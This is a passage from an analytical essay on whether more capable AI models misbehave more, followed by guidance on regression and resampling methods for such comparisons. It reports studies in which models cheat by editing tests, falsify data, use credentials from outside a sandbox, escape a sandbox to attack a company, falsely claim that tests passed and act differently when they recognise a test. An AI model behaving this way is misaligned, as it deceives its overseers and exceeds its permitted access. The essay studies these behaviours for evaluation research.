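Some more recent releases show large drops in misbehavior. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an agent away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. On Gray Swan's cheating test, the rate was 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 percent for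 Claude Opus 5.5, according to Faisal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes gains over Opus 5 in coding, agent tasks, mathematics and science, so capability rose in this pair while cheating fell.

| Older and newer model | What the test counted | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o3 | hacking a chess game | 36% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 | constraint violations | 40.0% | 62.8% |
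| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 | constraint violations | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | constraint violations | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | cheating on ordinary tasks | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos 5.2 | leaving a weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.1% |

Successive models from the same developer sometimes differ little in behavior. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes the UK institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks, which included three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. With 475 runs per model, differences of that size could be due to chance.

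The drops show that a developer can release a more capable model that misbehaves less on a given test. Because safety training changed too, we can't conclude that the added capability reduced misbehavior. Capability might have raised the rate while better training lowered it by more.

However, in tests of its conduct as a coding and computer-use agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. The upgrade therefore looks safer if misbehavior means cheating, but riskier if it means helping with malicious requests.

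The measured rate can also drop because the newer model recognizes the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 53 percent and 7 percent. On less obvious traps, Fable 5.2 still seemed to lie about its work and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. peralice calls these results, which come from a couple of days' work, tentative. If they hold up, greater capability can lower the measured rate without lowering the rate in ordinary use by the same amount. Anthropic has a similar worry about Mythos 5.2, which, more often than other recent Claude models, voiced suspicion that it was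 being tested.

### Changing one model at a time

An experiment on a single model avoids most of these problems, because the developer, the release date and nearly all of the training stay the same. The simplest such experiment changes the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. With a list of forbidden behaviors and a threat of automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5 percent. The models' underlying capability was the same under all three prompts.

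Part of the drop may be due to clearer rules, since a model might not have realized that a web search was off limits. Instructions also don't always reduce cheating. Four of the 22 models cheated more after a warning, though each had only 23 runs per prompt, so chance could account for some of these increases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes another test in which the cheating rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended.

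Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, changed a model's internal state instead of its instructions. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They had Qwen3.6-27B write stories about everyday tasks, some going well and others badly, with no cheating in any of them. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story as a "task going badly" direction. They could then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while it worked.

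They tested steering on a programming task with contradictory tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The first column gives the amount subtracted, as a fraction of the activations' overall size.

| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

At 0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but in the runs without cheating it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. Its scores on general capability tests stayed about the same. Cheating fell to 0 percent in the last row, but in 13 of 20 runs at that setting the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when they had failed, so it apparently stopped cheating because it no longer noticed a problem. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, raising cheating from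 41 to 87 percent on a second task.

This is good evidence that something other than capability affects cheating in Qwen, but it covers only two tasks and one model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the "going badly" state was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in cheating. Even in Qwen, most runs without cheating reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

The result also suggests how capability could *reduce* cheating. A stronger model fails less often on a given set of tasks, so it should spend less time in the state that leads to cheating. This would fit the earlier finding that agents hack more when games get harder. But a stronger model may also be better at finding shortcuts, so whether it cheats more or less overall would depend on the tasks. A developer who gives stronger models harder tasks could cancel the benefit.

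Training experiments can also change conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although the training was about giving advice, the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Two equally capable models could therefore differ greatly on a misbehavior test because of their safety training. But if they differed only because one had been trained on similar cases, the gap might not appear anywhere else.

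Misbehavior can spread through training in the same way. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks, some where cheating would do minor harm and others where it would do serious harm. After training on examples of low-harm cheating, models also cheated much more on the high-harm tasks. The researchers deliberately taught the models to cheat, but a developer could do it by accident if its training tasks contain shortcuts that nobody noticed.

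### Able to misbehave, inclined to misbehave

The causal claim is most convincing for misbehavior that takes skill. A model can't alter a grading script if it doesn't understand the code, and it can't take a shortcut it never notices. The larger gpt-oss model found a way to cheat that the smaller one did not look for. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A much weaker agent probably couldn't have done that, even if it had been willing to.

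To separate skill from willingness, we can write the rate of successful misbehavior as a product:

P(misbehaves) = P(notices the option) × P(chooses it once noticed) × P(carries it out once chosen)

The first and third factors are mostly ability, and the second is inclination. Two invented models show how far they can diverge.

| Model | Notices | Chooses | Carries out | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
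| Weak | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong | 80% | 25% | 90% | 18% |

As in the AgentHarm example, the strong model has the higher rate although it is only half as willing. Ability has a causal effect here. If a developer gave the weak model the strong model's ability without changing its willingness, its rate would rise from 5 to 36 percent. The strong model's rate is half that because it is half as willing.

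Some of the evidence points directly to inclination. Li and colleagues tested models in two scenarios where an agent analyzes experimental data, checks whether the results meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models committed violations in 16 of 24 runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 1 of 22 when it was for a grant renewal. The same 12 models took part in both scenarios, and the steps needed to falsify the data were nearly identical, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

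Models also cheat when they seem aware that they shouldn't. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. Li and colleagues measured this awareness by having each model judge its own violations afterward. The smaller gpt-oss model recognized 61 percent of its violations as unethical, and the larger one recognized 90 percent. For Qwen, the figures were 71 and 96 percent. The larger model was better at recognizing misconduct in both families, but it committed less misconduct only in the Qwen family.

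Inclination depends partly on ability, which complicates the product above. The larger Qwen model refused to skip the CT scan partly because it understood what could happen to the patient. A model that recognizes a test may choose differently for that reason alone. Greater capability can therefore change inclination too, and comparisons between the larger and smaller models in the two families suggest that it can either raise or lower it.

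The effect of skill also has a ceiling. In the table, a strong model that noticed every option and carried out everything it tried would misbehave 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent now. Any further increase would have to come from a change in what it chooses. But the ceiling applies separately to each kind of misbehavior. A model that is already fully skilled at editing test files may still be poor at escaping a sandbox, so further gains in skill could greatly raise its rate of sandbox escapes.

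## Statistical analysis that keeps the levels apart

An evaluator who has scores for individual responses can use a single regression to estimate both how two measures are related across models and how they are related across responses within a model. *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data* (Mundlak, 1978) developed the idea for economic data with repeated observations. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) recommends a version of it as the starting point for all grouped data.

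### One coefficient for each level

The method splits each response's boldness score into two parts: its model's average boldness and the response's distance from that average. Each part has its own coefficient, the change in deception when that part rises by one point. In the table of twelve responses from models A, B and C, the between-model coefficient is 1 and the within-model coefficient is 0. A regression on the undivided scores gives 0.73, which describes neither relation. This figure is a weighted average of the two coefficients, where the weight on the between-model coefficient is the share of the variation in boldness that lies between models.

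If the judge marks each response as deceptive or honest, the regression takes a logistic form:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β_within · (x − x̄ₘ) + β_between · x̄ₘ + uₘ + vₚ

P is the probability that a response by model *m* to prompt *p* is deceptive, so P/(1 − P) is the odds of deception. x is the response's boldness, x̄ₘ is model *m*'s average boldness, and β₀ sets the baseline. uₘ is model *m*'s remaining tendency to deceive, and vₚ is prompt *p*'s tendency to bring out deception. The regression assumes both follow bell curves centered on zero and estimates each curve's width from the data.

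Suppose β_within is −0.2 and β_between is 1.2. Raising a predictor by one point multiplies the odds by e^β. A response one point bolder than another from the same model therefore has 0.82 times the odds of being deceptive. When one model is one point bolder on average than another, its responses have 3.3 times the odds of being deceptive. The table gives the probability of deception for two models that differ only in average boldness.

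| Model | Response with boldness 4 | Response with boldness 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average boldness of 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Average boldness of 5 | 31% | 27% |

Each row compares responses from one model, and each column compares equally bold responses from different models. Within a column, the bolder model's response is about three times as likely to be deceptive. This gap corresponds to the difference between the coefficients, β_between − β_within, which is 1.4. Bell and colleagues call this difference the contextual effect, though they warn that "effect" need not mean a cause. If the difference were zero, knowing a model's average boldness would not help a reviewer predict whether a response was deceptive once they knew how bold that response was.

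Mundlak's version uses the undivided score and the model's average as the two predictors. The coefficient on the average is the contextual effect. The statistical software company Stata describes a test of whether this coefficient is zero. In a small panel, a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that the two levels have the same slope.

Many analysts include uₘ but don't split the boldness score into between-model and within-model parts, so their estimate again mixes the two coefficients. This time the weights depend on how precisely the data determine each coefficient. With hundreds of responses per model, the estimate is usually close to the within-model coefficient, so an analyst who reads it as a comparison of models can get even the sign wrong.

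In the logistic form, differences between models can still bias the within-model coefficient slightly. Bell and colleagues report that researchers had trouble producing severe bias in simulations. An analyst can check for bias by fitting a second regression with a separate intercept for each model and comparing the two within-model coefficients.

### Why separate intercepts can't estimate capability

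A regression with separate intercepts replaces β₀ + uₘ with a freely chosen number αₘ for each model. This protects the within-model coefficient from anything that is constant within a model, such as its developer, size or release date. For the same reason, it cannot estimate the effect of benchmark capability. Let cₘ be the model's benchmark score and γ the coefficient on it. For any number *k*,

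αₘ + γcₘ = (αₘ − *k*cₘ) + (γ + *k*)cₘ

The right-hand side has different intercepts and a different capability coefficient but gives the same prediction for every response, so the data can't distinguish γ = 0 from γ = 5, even with a million responses per model.

The version with uₘ can estimate γ because it assumes that the remaining differences between models follow a bell curve and are unrelated to capability. In effect, it fits a line through the models, so the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of models. Confounders such as safety training can still distort the estimate.

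Splitting capability into two parts helps somewhat. The first is the average capability of a developer's models, and the second is each model's difference from that average. The coefficient on the second part shows whether a developer's more capable models misbehave more than its less capable ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge, uses a related approach by letting the effect of model size differ between model families.

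### Slopes that differ between models

So far, β_within has been the same for every model. A random slope replaces it with β_within + sₘ, where sₘ is the difference between model *m*'s slope and the average slope. The regression assumes these differences also follow a bell curve, and it pulls the estimate for a model with few responses toward the average.

Leaving out random slopes can make a result look much more certain than it is. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, standard errors were too small whenever slopes varied but the regression assumed they were the same, and the usual "robust" correction barely helped. They also describe a reanalysis of a study that linked democracy to lower tariffs. With random slopes, the coefficient shrank from −0.227 to −0.143 and its standard error rose from 0.086 to 0.187, so the result was no longer significant. A single country, Bangladesh, accounted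 for most of the original relation.

An average slope near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), language models judged moral dilemmas written in English or Chinese. The average effect of the dilemma's language was close to zero because some models were more lenient when the dilemma was in Chinese and others were harsher. The regression allowed models to differ in overall leniency but not in how they responded to the language, so a reader who saw only the coefficient would conclude that language hardly mattered. *DEPART* (2026), another multilingual study, avoids this problem by giving each model its own slope for the predictor whose effect the researchers expected to vary across models.

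Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran a separate regression for each of 12 models and each behavioral task to see whether a model's descriptions of its own personality predicted its behavior in tests of risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. About 24 percent of the associations were significant, and 52 percent of those had the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what chance would give. Separate regressions keep opposite slopes from canceling out, but each can use only one model's data. Random slopes are a compromise, though a small panel of models may not have enough data to estimate more than one or two. Bell and colleagues suggest at least checking whether the main result holds when its slope can vary.

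### Shared prompts and noisy averages

When every model gets the same prompts, prompt and model effects are crossed, meaning each prompt's vₚ applies to the responses of all models. Without vₚ, the regression would treat 20 models' responses to one unusually tempting prompt as 20 independent pieces of evidence. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 27 percent of the variance in a set of 837 responses. Its main results held after adjusting for prompt effects.

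Prompts can also distort the within-model coefficient. A prompt with a tight deadline might make responses both bolder and more deceptive, so the two traits would correlate within every model even if neither affected the other. The analyst can remove this distortion by applying Mundlak's split to prompts as well and comparing responses to the same prompt. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) does this with puzzles, but it has only one result per model and puzzle, so it can't measure how a model's results vary when it repeats the same puzzle. Behavioral evaluators can measure this variation by running each prompt several times on each model.

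Error in the models' averages causes a different problem, because it pulls the between-model coefficient toward the within-model one. In a linear regression with equally many responses per model, the expected estimate is

*R* · β_between + (1 − *R*) · β_within

where *R* is the reliability of average boldness. Suppose the true coefficients are 1.2 between models and −0.2 within them. With a reliability of 0.34, which ten responses per model gave in the earlier example, the estimated between-model coefficient is only 0.28. With 300 responses and a reliability of 0.94, it is 1.12.

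To correct for random error in each model's average, the analyst shrinks it toward the overall average before splitting the scores. If the overall average is 4 and a model with a reliability of 0.34 averages 6, its corrected average is 4 + 0.34 × 2, or about 4.7. The analyst then measures each response's distance from the corrected average. Shrinking does not correct a judge's lasting biases.

### The uncertainty of a small panel

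Even perfect averages leave a model-level correlation uncertain if the panel is small. To calculate an interval for a correlation *r* from *n* independent models, we first convert it to

z = ½ · ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.44 and 20 models, z is 0.472 and its standard error is 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.00 to 0.74. The true correlation could be negligible or very strong.

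| Independent models | 95% interval around *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.26 to 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.00 to 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

Models from one developer are not independent, so the real interval is usually wider. Suppose the 20 models come from five developers with four models each, and differences between developers account for 60 percent of the variance in both traits. By a standard approximation for weak correlations, the 20 models provide as much information as about 10 independent models, since 20/(1 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 10. The interval in the first row of the table would then be closer to the truth than the one in the second.

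Resampling by developer takes this dependence into account. Consider an invented panel of eight models from four developers.

| Developer | Capability of its two models | Misbehavior of its two models | Correlation without this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40, 50 | 3, 2 | 0.94 |
| F | 45, 55 | 2, 3 | 0.89 |
| G | 50, 60 | 3, 2 | 0.95 |
| H | 80, 90 | 7, 8 | −0.26 |

The correlation across all eight models is 0.90, and the formula that assumes the models are independent gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.98. To resample by developer, we draw four times from the four developers, with replacement, and include both of a developer's models each time it is drawn. We then compute the correlation and repeat the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results run from −0.76 to 1.00. The interval is so wide because about a third of the samples don't include developer H, and the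 positive correlation depends on H.

Leaving out one developer at a time, as in the last column, identifies the source of the problem. Both checks are useful, but with only four developers the resampled interval is too rough to take literally. An evaluator with so few developers should publish the table and avoid general claims about capable models.

Resampling whole groups doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks models by how well they propose research ideas. It has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups, with the same background literature within each group. Resampling the groups instead of individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11 to 27 percent but didn't change the ranking.

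A correlation can also hold whichever group is left out, yet be weak within individual groups. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports both results for a score that ranks candidates for merging, which combines trained models into one. When the candidates built on each base model were left out in turn, the correlation among the rest was between 0.67 and 0.71. Among the candidates left out, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.75, with a median of 0.28. A score that works across a varied pool may therefore be little help in choosing between similar candidates.

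### Reward hacking in seven models

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared models' answers to questions about shortcuts with their behavior. Each model first answered 200 workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. Five of the models then worked on 20 programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass every test. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its solution to pass the faulty test. The researchers varied the pressure on the agent and whether it saw a note that a human auditor would review every change.

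Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each model fails when a model's rate is exactly zero, because that model's best-fitting intercept is minus infinity. Ozer and Nti used Firth's method, which adds a small penalty that keeps the estimates finite. For a single rate, this is the same as adding half a run with cheating and half a run without, so 0 of 120 becomes 0.5 of 121, or 0.4 percent.

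*Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, handled the same problem by fitting its regression without three models that had no harmful outcomes. This exclusion has little effect on estimates of what changes behavior within a model, but it would badly distort a comparison between models because it removes the safest ones.

Across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, the models' stated willingness to take shortcuts had a rank correlation of 0.30 with their cheating (*p* = 0.27). That *p*-value is too low, because the 15 results come from only five models and aren't independent. Three of the five models never chose a shortcut in any dilemma, so nine of the 15 combinations have a stated willingness of zero, and only DeepSeek and Qwen could show a relation within a model. Adding Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 lowered the correlation to 0.08 across 21 combinations. These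 results don't rule out a moderate relation. GPT-5.6 Sol by itself is stronger evidence that a model's stated refusals don't guarantee its conduct, since it never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but still cheated.

Ozer and Nti considered seven models too few to estimate a normal distribution of model effects, so they gave each model its own intercept. This let them estimate the effects of pressure and the auditor's note, which varied within each model, but not the effect of capability, which did not. Across the five models they had planned to test, the note multiplied the odds of cheating by an estimated 0.60, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.02, but its effect differed greatly between models.

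| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

In a later experiment, the prompt stated that the specification took priority over the tests, and none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. The original differences in cheating rates between models may therefore mostly reflect how each model resolved conflicting instructions, not how willing it was to break a clear rule.

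### Removing model effects from pairs

Some studies score pairs of models, which creates another kind of dependence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They measured how well two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, since texts with a similar structure take less space as one file. They also measured how much more often than chance the two models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

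The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. One model with an odd style could make all 37 of its pairs look different. Tieman and Markou therefore write the score for models *i* and *j* as

x_ij = μ + g_i + g_j + e_ij

where μ is the average over all pairs, g_i and g_j are the effects of the two models, and e_ij belongs to the pair. If the average is 5 and the models' effects are +2 and +1, we would expect a score of 8. An observed 7 is above average, but the two models are still more alike than expected (e_ij = −1).

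Before this adjustment, pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. After the researchers removed the model effects from both measures, the correlation was −0.257 (interval −0.367 to −0.147). The relation therefore doesn't come from a few models with unusual styles, but the two estimates are too close to show that the adjustment strengthened it.

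That interval reflects variation across the ten benchmarks, all of which tested the same 38 models. To account for the choice of models, Tieman and Markou also resampled models instead of pairs. For the unadjusted measure, the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the resulting interval excluded zero on only four. This is reasonable evidence for a modest relation among these 38 models, and weaker evidence that it would hold in another set of models.

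### Agent leaderboards

The score of an AI agent depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted logistic regressions with crossed effects for models, tasks and scaffolds to results from agent leaderboards. For a benchmark with *n*_T tasks and *n*_S scaffolds, they calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

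V_M / (V_M + V_MT/*n*_T + V_MS/*n*_S + V_e/(*n*_T*n*_S))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT the variance from models doing unusually well on particular tasks, V_MS the same for particular scaffolds, and V_e the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *n*_T but leaves V_MS/*n*_S unchanged.

Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, so adding scaffolds would help more than adding tasks. Low reliability weakens any observed correlation with capability. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.148, a true correlation of 0.70 with misbehavior would shrink to 0.70 × √0.148, or about 0.27, even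 if misbehavior were measured perfectly.

Hardy and colleagues also compared their adjusted model scores with four outside benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models two lists put in the same order. For one benchmark, with six models, τ was 0.33 for simple averages (interval −0.52 to 0.85) and 0.87 for the adjusted scores (interval 0.38 to 0.98). These intervals overlap widely. The adjusted scores agreed more closely than the simple averages with all four benchmarks, which is encouraging, but the same models may appear in several of the comparisons.

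HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, provides software for regressions of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding items and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives about 78 percent, which is close to the reasoning score because most of the items tested reasoning. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two scores, with a much wider interval, since two areas provide little information about a third. The framework can also handle tasks that agents always or never solve. However, the institute lists estimating correlations across related tasks as a possible extension, so an evaluator who wants the between-model and within-model coefficients would have to specify that regression.

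These regressions require more assumptions than simple averages do. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST, compares the two approaches on real and simulated benchmark data. According to the report, well-specified regressions gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averages and measured uncertainty more efficiently, and analysts can check some of the extra assumptions. Averages with valid error bars may therefore be enough to rank models. To make a claim about how two traits relate, analysts need the regression, or at least separate correlations for the two levels.

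### What a paper should report

A paper that correlates two traits across language models should include:

- **Both correlations.** It should give the model-level and the within-model correlation, each with an interval, and the range of within-model correlations across models. If one trait is benchmark capability, it should state that no within-model correlation exists.
- **The between-model share of each trait**, along with the number of responses per model, so that readers can work out how reliable the averages are.
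- **The number of models and of developers**, the rule for counting versions and reasoning settings as separate models, and the correlation with each developer left out.
- **The level of the conclusion.** The abstract should make clear whether the claim concerns models or individual responses.
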